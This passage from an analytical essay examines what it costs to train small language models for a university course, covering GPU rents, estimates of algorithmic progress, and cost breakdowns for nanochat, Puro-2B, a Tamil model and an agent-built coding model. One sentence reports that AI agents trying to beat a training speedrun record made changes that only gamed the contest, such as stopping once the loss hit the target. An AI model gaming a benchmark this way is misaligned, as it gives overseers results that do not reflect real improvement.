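SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps to arrange rental deals, so it has a financial interest in the booming market it reports on. But later figures from other sources suggest that rents remained high. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that actual transactions averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Sarı's November medians were $3.92 on demand and $3.26 for reserved chips.

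Each of these numbers covers a different set of suppliers and types of contract, so together they don't form a time series. A large customer negotiates something close to the transaction price, but a class that wants one machine for an afternoon will usually pay the advertised price.

The latest news on chip rents is mixed. Rents for the H100, H200 and B200 rose in the week to 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B200 reached $9.52 an hour, while the newer B300 fell to $10.85. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that Anthropic was handing back rented chips and that SpaceX, which rents out part of its data centres, had cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11.

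Parekh adds that stock investors are watching for a glut of chips. H100 rents show little sign of one so far. A lasting surplus should eventually lower them, because customers who can get a Blackwell chip for less have no reason to keep paying today's prices for an H100.

### What this does to a course's bill

The 3.04-hour nanochat run took 24.3 GPU-hours. The table shows its cost at three rental prices, next to the later record of 1.65 hours.

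| Price per GPU-hour | 3.04-hour run | 1.65-hour run | 60 students, 1.65 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $49 | $26 | $1,584 |
| $3 | $73 | $40 | $2,376 |
| $4 | $97 | $53 | $3,168 |

The technology is the same in every row. A lecturer who budgeted for a rental price of $2 and paid $4 would have lost the equivalent of 1.7 years of hardware progress at Epoch AI's rate. Training a GPT-2-grade model still costs no more than $100 per student at every price in the table. Rental prices matter more for a good 2024 model, which was already at the limit of a class budget.

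Shopping around can affect the price as much as the market trend does. In early November, advertised H200 prices ranged from $2.09 an hour at one supplier to $13.78 at Microsoft, though the machines weren't identical. One supplier offered the H100 at a median of $1.79 an hour, less than half the overall median.

Suppliers also rent out idle chips at a discount, on the condition that they can take them back at any time. The typical discount was 46% for the group of chips that includes the H100. If the H100 gets that discount, the 3.04-hour run costs about $51. This arrangement suits a short run that regularly saves its progress, but an interruption could be a problem for a class with a deadline that evening.

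### Will rents come back down?

The optimistic view is that this is an ordinary shortage that new supply will end. H100 rental prices were also high in 2023, and then fell for two years. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year.

Owners could also afford to charge much less. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025, which is about $0.59 an hour over five years of constant use. Owners also pay for the server, network, building and electricity, and no chip is busy all the time, but $0.59 is still far below $3.92.

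The pessimistic view is that universities now have to compete with companies that earn money from every chip they can get. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that its spending is growing fourfold a year. At about $1,250 a second, Anthropic spends the whole bill for 60 students at $3 per GPU-hour in two seconds. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Spending at both companies is growing faster than the supply of new computing power, although some of the increase pays for higher prices.

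The large AI companies also reserve new chips for four or five years at a time, and they have been renewing their contracts for old ones. Normally, a university could wait for last year's hardware to become cheap, but this only works if commercial customers stop wanting it. Chips from before 2020 have continued to fall in price. Sarı's median for them went from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, but a modern training program is slow on them and may not run at all.

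The optimistic view seems more likely to be right about the direction of rents over the next few years. The gap between rents and the cost of the chips gives companies a strong reason to build more capacity, and the first price cuts have already come. But the shortage in 2026 showed that old chips don't automatically get cheaper. A university that expects the same computing to cost a third less each year is relying on its suppliers to pass on their savings, which they didn't do this year.

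### Free public computing

Instead of renting, academics can use some government-funded computers free of charge. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has more than 5,000 processors. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource began as a pilot in 2024 and took requests from teachers as well as researchers. These resources are large by academic standards, but the largest known commercial data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s.

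FABRIC, a research network funded by the US National Science Foundation, is an example of what a smaller programme can offer. It has 173 GPUs at 39 sites in North America and Europe, so a single site may have only a few to spare. In *Performance of Small Language Model Pretraining on FABRIC*, Rao (2026) pretrained versions of GPT-2 on the network using four GPUs at a time, sometimes with two in Georgia and two in Amsterdam. A message took up to a tenth of a second to travel between sites, which is a long time for processors that have to exchange results after every step of training. Software that planned how to divide the model between sites helped considerably.

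The cards were also old, and some were of different types because other academics were using the rest. In a test at one site in Texas, the best method reached 8.7 trillion FLOP per second. Even if each of the four cards ran at that speed, a computation the size of nanochat's January run would take about 13 days. That is acceptable for one free run in a term. If 60 students each wanted four cards at the same time, they would need 240, more than the whole network has.

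## How much have better methods and data cut the cost of a small training run?

Training a model to match GPT-2 was nearly 600 times cheaper in January 2026 than in 2019. Cheaper computation explains a factor of roughly 20 to 35. The remaining factor of roughly 16 to 27 came from better training methods and better text, which reduced the amount of computation needed. Small builders may not be able to count on many more savings of this kind, because the most detailed study of past improvements suggests that the biggest ones mainly helped large training runs.

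### Counting savings in compute

Researchers compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance:

compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

The hypothetical $200 run described earlier used 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If a new method reaches the same loss with 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, its compute-equivalent gain is 3 and the cost of the run falls to $67, assuming each operation costs the same as before. If the method also halves the processors' useful speed, the cost falls only to $133.

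The gain can also depend on the size of the run. For example, a new method might cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 in a small run and 30 in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function f(C), where C is the compute used with the old method. The new method can match the old one's result with C ÷ f(C).

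### Estimates from past models

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others that analysed hundreds of published models. It found that the compute needed for a fixed performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it halves every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.83 a year. But developers were using much more compute over the same period, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress came from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the estimate about tenfold.

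A newer estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the training recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k). They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a factor of about 6.

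The range around that figure runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Because k is inside an exponential, small changes to it change the estimate a lot. The estimate is a factor of 4 a year from the Llama 2 models alone and 20 from the Llama 3.1 models, which Ho and colleagues find suspicious. When they looked only at the models with the best recipes at each date, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

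There are two reasons not to apply the sixfold rate to a student's bill. First, the scores are for finished models, including recent ones that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Writing out this reasoning raises benchmark scores without any improvement in pretraining, and it makes the model more expensive to use. Second, Ho and colleagues assumed that progress is equally fast at every scale, because they didn't have enough data to test this.

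### Most of the gain needed scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested this, first by looking for the 22,000-fold gain in individual inventions. They ran ablation experiments on a small Transformer, the type of model behind current chatbots, changing one component at a time and measuring how much more or less compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the method for representing word order, the method for keeping the model's internal numbers in a sensible range, and the optimiser, which is the rule that turns the measured error into changes to the parameters.

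Most of these changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2, and different schedules for the size of the training steps made almost no difference. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch to the Transformer from its predecessor, gives a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes gained only a factor of 7.9, because improvements often fix the same problem. Gundlach and colleagues then added rough figures from other research for better text, better ways of cutting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs. With these, the total gain at small scale was still only a factor of about 76, nearly 300 times less than 22,000.

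To explain the difference, they looked at how the gains change with scale. They trained modern Transformers, Transformers without the improvements made since 2017, and LSTMs, the leading type of language model before the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and must carry any information it will use later in a fixed-size memory, whereas a Transformer can access any earlier token directly.

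The two kinds of Transformer improved with compute at almost the same rate. LSTMs improved more slowly, so they fell further behind as the runs got larger. At an easy loss target the modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and at a harder one 29 times less.

The compute-equivalent gain changes with scale because the scaling laws for the LSTM and the Transformer have different exponents. If the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^−a for the LSTM and as C^−b for the Transformer, where C is training compute and b is larger than a, the gain grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). If a were 80% of b, for example, every tenfold increase in compute would multiply the gain by about 1.6.

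Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023. They also calculated the benefit of following Chinchilla's advice on model size instead of Kaplan's, and found that this benefit also grows with scale.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 | 72% |
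| From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from the logarithm of the gain because the gains multiply. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88%. This still leaves a factor of 6.5 in the 2024 estimate unexplained, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better text, many small inventions or errors in their own exponents may account for it.

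### Why this matters for a small builder

The same invention yields a larger gain when more compute is used, so its benefit grows for a company that spends more on compute every year, while a builder with a fixed budget gets the gain only once. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give in ten years.

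A university class, however, would use far more than 10¹⁶ FLOP. Nanochat's January run used roughly 4,000 times that amount, and the two Puro-2B runs used 1.1 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, one below and one above the 2023 budget in the table. According to the study's extrapolation, a class that trained Puro-2B would get almost the full benefit of the Transformer.

But a class today already starts from a Transformer, so it can't benefit again from the switch away from LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of starting point can mislead, using a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary Transformers. For the class, the relevant comparison is between the current training recipe and the next one.

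The study's main weakness is that its models were small, with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. Training the largest at 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the table above relies on trends holding over a further factor of 100,000 in compute. When the team varied the difference between the exponents by 25% up or down, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the exact multipliers are sensitive to that difference. The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

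The study also stops in 2023 and includes no experiments with different training text. Both omissions matter for nanochat.

### Splitting nanochat's 600-fold saving

Nanochat provides a check at a size students use. The 2019 run took 5,376 chip-hours and the 2026 run took 24.3 GPU-hours. OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 doesn't give the model's training compute, so the split has to start from the hardware. Google's TPU v3 has a peak speed of 123 trillion FLOP per second, and the H100 about 990 trillion. The table assumes that both chips ran at half their peak speed.

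| | 2019 | January 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 27.5 |
| Price per 10¹⁸ FLOP | $36 | $1.68 | 21.5 |
| Total cost | $43,008 | $73 | 589 |

The 2019 chips probably ran at less than the assumed half of their peak speed, because training software has improved a lot since then. If they ran at 30% of peak, the reduction in operations is about 16-fold instead of 27-fold, and the reduction in price per operation rises to about 36-fold. Over seven years, a 16- to 27-fold reduction in operations is a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 a year. Separate estimates for a smaller GPT-2 model in the NanoGPT speedrun are 1.6 to 1.7 a year.

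That is much slower than the headline rates of threefold or sixfold a year, which supports Gundlach and colleagues. But the total gain is larger than their figures for individual methods would predict. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the 352-fold gain does not apply here, and the other changes they counted give a combined gain of only 2.6-fold. That leaves a factor of about 10 unexplained if the total gain is 27-fold, or about 6 if it is 16-fold, the lower estimate.

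Better text could account for much of this. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, which is a crude filter. Nanochat's January run used pages a classifier had picked for educational value. Gundlach and colleagues note that most older web collections differ in efficiency by at most a factor of 3, but that the developers of DCLM, a heavily filtered collection, claim a tenfold gain. If that claim holds for these two runs, filtering alone explains what is left. If the true factor is 3, something else must account for another factor of 2 to 3.5.

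GPT-2's training recipe was probably wasteful. With 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can be trained on about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI's dataset held 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly 10 billion tokens, so the model would have gone through it about 13 times, with less benefit from each repetition. The model's size was less of a problem, since Chinchilla's rule gives about 3 billion parameters for that much compute, only twice what GPT-2 had. Some of nanochat's saving therefore comes from correcting one old run's mistakes, and that part of the saving can't be repeated.

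The choice of metric also favours nanochat. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss, while nanochat's target is the CORE score, which the DCLM project created to compare collections of training text. Educational pages are likely to help more with exam-style questions than with predicting text in general. A student who wants a model that answers questions does get this benefit, but the factor of 27 would be smaller if the target were loss on ordinary web pages.

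I can't separate the effects of better methods and better data using existing figures. The obvious test would be to train nanochat's current model on GPT-2's original text, but nobody seems to have done this. I think better text helped more than better model design for runs of this size.

 The likeliest next source of savings is therefore also text, which a class can download as easily as code.

### What developers changed

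Nanochat and Puro-2B both use an optimiser called Muon. The usual optimiser, AdamW, sizes each parameter's change separately. Muon adjusts a whole table of parameters together and evens out the change so that a few directions don't dominate each step. It first appeared in a record-setting entry to the NanoGPT speedrun, and two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later used it.

Luo and colleagues used a variant of Muon, called MuonH, that keeps each table at a constant overall size and fixes the size of each step relative to it. With ordinary Muon, the relative steps shrank quickly early in training, so the model learned fast at first and had little room to improve at the end. In a test on a model with 170 million parameters, MuonH finished with a loss of 3.029, against 3.073 for ordinary Muon. Ordinary Muon reached 3.030 when the team made it follow the same relative step sizes as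 MuonH, so almost all of the benefit came from controlling the step sizes.

Faster attention code also saves money, by reducing the time the processor spends waiting for memory. Attention is the part of a Transformer that relates each token to the earlier ones. A simple program writes a huge table of these relations to the GPU's main memory and then reads it back. FlashAttention, a widely used alternative, processes the table in small blocks that fit into faster memory on the chip and produces the same result. In the NanoGPT speedrun, switching to a ready-made attention library made training about 30% faster.

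This kind of improvement barely changes the number of operations, so in the split above it counts as cheaper arithmetic. Programmers as well as chip makers therefore contributed to that factor of 20 to 35.

To choose text for Puro-2B, Luo and colleagues briefly trained a small existing model on a sample from each candidate source and tested it on 15 benchmarks. One source, DCLM, comes with a quality score for each page. A sample from the top of its ranking came third among all the samples, while one from a quarter of the way down came eleventh. For the second phase of training, the team kept only about the top 5% of DCLM and raised the share of mathematics from 7% to 18%.

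The team then sorted the text within each source that had quality scores, so that the model trained on the worst pages first and the best last. Training steps normally shrink towards the end, which would have made the model learn least from the best text. For the final stretch, the team therefore held the step size constant and averaged the parameters of six late versions of the model to smooth out the noise that larger steps cause.

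### Puro-2B's savings don't multiply

Luo and colleagues estimated how much each choice saved:

| Choice | Saving | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 cards instead of rented H200s | 2.7× | Advertised speeds and prices |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic | 1.34× | Test runs at 20 tokens per parameter |
| MuonH instead of Muon | 1.19× | Test runs at 20 tokens per parameter |
| Ordered text | 1.65× | Full-size run, against a fitted cost curve |
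| Ordered text, constant steps and averaging | 2.40× | Full-size run, against the same curve |

The combined saving may be far from the product of these numbers, which is about 10 if we leave out the 1.65 already included in the 2.40. Each saving has its own baseline, and the team never trained a model with none of these choices to see what it would cost. The tests of MuonH and 8-bit arithmetic used 20 tokens per parameter, while the best Puro-2B used about 700. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, multiplying the gains predicted 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

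The two largest savings from better methods are also based on small differences in score. With shuffled text, the model averaged 55.99 on the 15 benchmarks. Ordered text raised this to 57.17, and the full recipe raised it to 57.81. Scores rise so slowly with spending that the total gain of 1.8 points counts as a 2.4-fold saving.

Luo and colleagues warn that some benchmark questions may have leaked into the later text, which would exaggerate the benefit of ordering. They also tried three versions of the final stretch of training and kept the best one. Averaging alone, with shuffled text, lowered the score by 0.42 points.

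Still, the advantage survived further training. After both models were trained on the same mathematics problems, the one with the full recipe solved 68.7% of a set of school problems and the other solved 66.9%. After longer training on a broader mixture, it led by 76.1% to 74.1%. Leaked questions alone are unlikely to explain a lead that lasts through this much extra training, so the recipe probably helps, though perhaps by less than a factor of 2.4.

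### Who finds the improvements, and at what cost?

The NanoGPT speedrun gives an unusually complete history of small improvements. Contestants train a model until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text, always on eight H100s, so none of the progress comes from newer chips. The contest started with the design of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

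Most of this speedup came from existing ideas. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, and adaptations of existing ideas contributed a further factor of 3.0. New inventions, including Muon, contributed a factor of only 1.6. These categories come from an AI-assisted reading of the code, so the boundaries between them are rough. Inventions accounted for one of the first 20 records, but a third of the later ones, once contestants had used up the published ideas.

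A student who copies the current code benefits from two years of other people's work for free. Paying for further improvements would make no sense for a class. Interviews with two leading contestants and AI estimates of the work behind other records suggest that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. A 1.43-minute run costs about 57 cents at $24 an hour, so a class would have to repeat it more than 400,000 times to recover that expense.

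AI agents might do the work for less. In an experiment reported in July 2026, researchers had six AI models try to beat the March record, each with up to $10,000 to spend on computing and on running the model itself. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, produced no improvement that the researchers could confirm by repeating the measurements.

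The researchers also calculated that agents were better value than people up to a budget of $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Beyond that, the agents ran out of good ideas and people were better value. These limits depend heavily on the price of human work. If a 1% improvement by people costs $1,000, the limit is less than $200, and if it costs $10,000, the limit is roughly $9,000 to $14,000.

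Some of the agents' changes were also useless outside the contest, such as stopping as soon as the loss reached the target. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's. But in most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on experiments, many of them probably unnecessary. A better setup would have made the agents cheaper, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

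### Small labs can still invent things

Discovering better methods does not always require a large company's computing resources, even if the largest gains appear only at scale. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took no more compute to develop than GPT-2's training run. About half could have been developed on hardware no faster than eight H100s, the machine that nanochat uses.

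Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original 2017 Transformer paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about the same as nanochat's January run. The Transformer accounts for most of the 3,360-fold gain reported by Gundlach and colleagues, yet developing it today would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who knew what to try.

Finding out what to try is the expensive part, and Barnett's figures don't include experiments that failed or were never published, or later work to check that an idea still helps in a large model. Developing new ideas is also getting more expensive. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than hardware became cheaper. If that continued, the typical innovation of this kind in 2028 would need 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as 60 runs of the best Puro-2B.

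### Progress that students can't use yet

The leading companies' pretraining has recently improved much faster than the history of small runs would suggest. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict text before post-training, measured by log-perplexity, another name for loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models.

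*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, fits two straight lines to this record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. The acceleration is remarkable because scaling laws predict that each further reduction should be harder than the last. But the test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so the figures measure progress on programming more than on language in general.

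The acceleration may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power at once. In that case, the acceleration reflects OpenAI catching up. A few months of data are not enough to tell whether this explanation is right, and the data don't separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs.

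Anthropic has now also released its own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in post-training, including much of its ability to solve science problems and write code. A falling loss curve therefore only partly shows how fast the most capable models are improving.

The methods behind these curves can lower a student's bill only if they become public. Some frontier methods spread quickly. DeepSeek published its technique for training with 8-bit numbers, and Luo and colleagues used it on gaming cards. But OpenAI's loss record contains no training recipe that a class could copy. If the new methods work best at large scale, a class might gain little from them even after they are published.

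## What does the price of a training run leave out?

The $4,370 price of the cheaper Puro-2B covers one successful run of a recipe that already works. This is the marginal cost, the extra cost of producing one more model. The full cost also includes finding the recipe and can be several times higher. A course that copies a published recipe can budget for the marginal cost plus something for accidents, but anyone who wants a model that has no recipe yet has to pay the full cost.

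### What Puro-2B's price covers

Luo and colleagues are unusually open about what their price leaves out. They count costs only from the point when the training text has been filtered, mixed and cut into files until the end of pretraining. They exclude data preparation, small test models, failed runs, post-training, evaluation, storage, networking and their own working time. They call the result a "narrowly defined marginal accelerator cost".

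Their paper contains enough information to work out a minimum for some of the rest. To find out whether ordered text was better than shuffled text, the team trained two full-length versions from the same first phase:

$1,840 + 2 × $5,050 = $11,940

That is 1.7 times the $6,890 price of the best version, and it still leaves out the shorter versions and all the small tests. A test of a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, takes only about 2% of the compute of the final run, but fifty such tests cost about as much as the final run.

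Idle hardware would also raise the cost. If the cards stood idle half the time, each useful hour would cost nearly twice the team's rate of $0.31, because electricity is the only expense that would fall.

### How much goes on experiments?

*The Smol Training Playbook*, Hugging Face's account of training SmolLM3-3B, gives the best public figures for a small model. The main run took 276,480 GPU-hours. Test runs and debugging, including a fault that forced a restart, took another 161,280, or 58% as many as the main run. Luo and colleagues estimate that repeating SmolLM3 would cost $719,000. If the same ratio applies, the test runs and debugging cost about $420,000 more.

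The share of computing used outside the final training run seems to be larger at the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of that went to the final training runs of released models. The difference makes sense, since Hugging Face mostly combined known methods while OpenAI was also looking for new ones.

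In its technical report on the V3 model, DeepSeek priced the final training run at $5.6 million and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many news reports in early 2025 still treated that figure as the cost of developing the model.

Readers could make the same mistake with Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Magic, a company that builds coding models, reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about 50 times less compute, for roughly $500,000. The comparison measures how well each model predicts unseen text, including private code and research papers. Magic says only that developing the recipe took "a while", and gives no price for that work. The $500,000 is what Magic would pay to train that model again, so a competitor without the recipe would have to spend more.

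### A Tamil model for $13,900

Agaram 2.5B, a model for Tamil speakers, is a better guide to what a small group spends when it can't just copy a recipe. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) report in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* that they used about $13,900 in compute credits and paid services on two models, the released one and a smaller predecessor that was weak at conversation.

The final model has 2.53 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens, so its pretraining took about 7.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. On H100s at $3 an hour, running at 30% to 50% of their peak speed, that would cost between $1,300 and $2,100, or roughly 9% to 15% of the total. The rest paid for the first model, post-training, tests and failures.

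Attempts to train the first model on rented machines with eight H200s failed for about three weeks, because the connection between processors dropped or the program couldn't resume from a saved copy. (The team can't have rented a machine for the whole three weeks, because at $4 per GPU-hour that would have cost more than the entire project.) When a run finally worked, the machine shut down before anyone had copied the final model, and the team had to repeat the last 4,221 training steps.

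Other spending went to experiments with useful negative results. Before training the first model, the team compared the ordinary Transformer with hybrid designs intended to handle long passages more efficiently. They trained a model of about 91 million parameters for each design, three times from different random starting points. The best hybrid was level with the Transformer after 25,000 steps but clearly behind after 75,000. A shorter, cheaper test could have led the team to choose the wrong design.

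Post-training also took several attempts. The team spent two months post-training the first model, and most methods improved whatever they targeted but not open conversation. The model also tended to copy passages from its input. The team then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same examples and it did the same, so the fault was probably in the examples. For the second model, the team opened a chat version to the public for four days, saw where it failed and redid the post-training from the pretrained model.

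The price of a single training run leaves out failed experiments, which aren't unusual. *nanochat d24 base champion*, a model trained at home on a gaming graphics card, comes with a log of 14 post-training recipes that failed and eight more mixtures of examples that didn't beat the best one.

### The unpaid work

Most of the human effort on the first Agaram model went into its data. The team searched 178 datasets on one website and 136 on another without finding a large, clean collection of Tamil prose to add. They turned to scanned books, and by mid-June software had converted 625,048 pages into text.

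The filters for that text made mistakes that only a reader of Tamil could catch. One rule caused about half of all rejections, but when Kumaresan and a volunteer read 41 passages it had rejected, 37 were usable. An AI judge also gave a score of 0.97 to a question and answer based on a passage that was mostly one repeated letter.

Evaluation also required human work. Because Tamil has few benchmarks, a native speaker wrote new test prompts after the training data was fixed, and the team withheld 100 of them until the final comparison.

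The $13,900 includes none of this labour. Kumaresan began collecting data in December 2025, and two volunteers worked on the project from June until the release in October. At $150 an hour, the rate used earlier for speedrun contestants, $13,900 would pay for 93 hours. Three people working for months must have put in far more, so at professional rates labour would be the largest item by a wide margin.

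Labour is also expensive for large companies, although they spend far more on computing. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Ben Cottier and others, 2024) estimated that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four large models, including GPT-4.

### One researcher and a lot of agents

Mirendil, a San Francisco company founded by two former Anthropic researchers, is trying to remove most of the staff cost. In October 2026 it announced Mirendil-Base, a coding model with between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters. According to Mirendil (2026), one researcher working with AI agents trained it from scratch in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of compute.

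The researcher chose what to try and which results to trust, while the agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed the failures. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) reports that the $10 million covers use of the agents, data processing, preliminary experiments and the final run. It therefore covers much more of the cost than the figures for Puro-2B and Magic do.

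| Published price | Final run | Experiments and failed runs | Data processing | Post-training | Salaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B, $6,890 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Magic, about $500,000 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Agaram, about $13,900 for two models | Yes | Yes | Only what the team paid for | Yes | No |
| Mirendil-Base, under $10 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Including salary would barely change the price of Mirendil-Base if one person did the work alone. Even at $1 million a year, three and a half months would add less than $300,000, or about 3%. But the company employs around 20 people, most of them from leading AI laboratories, and some of their earlier work very likely helped. Mirendil had also raised $200 million by June and raised another $1 billion in November.

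There is little evidence that the model is good. In Mirendil's own test of how well five models predict code from seven outside repositories, Mirendil-Base came second with 0.222, behind Kimi K3 with 0.193 (lower is better). A Chinese commentary, 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), points out that post-training usually makes a model worse at this kind of prediction. Kimi K3 had been post-trained and Mirendil-Base hadn't, so the real gap is probably wider. Mirendil has since post-trained the model into a coding assistant called Fern, but nobody outside the company seems to have published an evaluation of either.

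字母榜 also argues that the barrier to training a large model has barely fallen, because few people have $10 million or the experience to direct the agents. That seems right about the money. But if the result holds up, it suggests that training a competitive large model no longer requires a large staff. This would most help a group that can pay for the computing but can't hire fifty specialists. A university class is in the opposite position, with plenty of people and very little computing.

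### Where a cheap run gets its data

A nanochat run costs so little partly because others have already done the expensive work on the data. Willison writes in *nanochat* that the original version trained on about 24 gigabytes of FineWeb-Edu, a free collection of educational web pages, and then on several sets of conversations and exam questions.

Hugging Face made FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb, its collection of about 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text. The pages came from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has been copying the web for years. Hugging Face had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, grade about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. It used these grades to train a much smaller classifier model that could grade pages quickly. It then ran the classifier over all of FineWeb and kept the pages that scored at least 3. This removed more than 90%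 of the text and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

Running the classifier took about 6,000 GPU-hours on H100s, nearly 250 times as much as nanochat's January run, and would cost $18,000 at $3 an hour. Before that, Meta had used 6.4 million GPU-hours to train the Llama model that supplied the grades, which would cost about $19 million at the same price. A student who pays $73 for a model benefits from this earlier work without paying for it.

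Nanochat's original recipe also relied on existing conversations, taking 460,000 examples from SmolTalk, a dataset written mostly by larger models. Training a model on a stronger model's output is called distillation, though in a narrower technical sense the word means training a small model to copy the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each token. Chai describes the small coding models trained on agents' records as having "no teacher", which is true only in the narrower sense.

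Synthetic text, which is written by a model, has also become common in pretraining. AI Engineer (2026) summarises a conference talk that gives the large model Trinity Large as an example. Its developers had a model reword existing passages in several ways while keeping the same information. Trinity Large was then trained on each fact in different wordings, which taught it more than repeating identical text would have. Generating these versions costs money, but if the developers publish them, others can use them for free. Puro-2B's training text also includes synthetic examples, and Luo and colleagues mostly relied on quality scores that came with the datasets they downloaded.

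A laboratory with enough money can do without most of these inputs. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human writing, processed every source itself and chose not to generate any synthetic text. Mirendil says it used only public data, with no distillation or synthetic text. But its agents presumably ran on other companies' models, because Mirendil-Base was its first, so its code almost certainly depended on a stronger model even if its training text did not.

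### Are the low prices misleading?

The $73 price of training a language model leaves out the millions of dollars other people spent to make it possible. This is reasonable, because the tools they built exist either way and one more user adds almost nothing to their cost. Similarly, when a student writes a compiler for a course, nobody adds the cost of developing the operating system and programming language the student uses, even though those took years to build.

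The average cost of a run depends on how many people share the preparation:

average cost per run = price of the run + cost of preparation ÷ number of runs

Running the classifier for FineWeb-Edu cost $18,000. If only one student ever used the dataset, that would bring the cost of a $73 model to about $18,000. Spread over 10,000 runs, it adds $1.80 to each. For a course that uses popular public datasets, the marginal price the university pays is therefore close to the true average cost.

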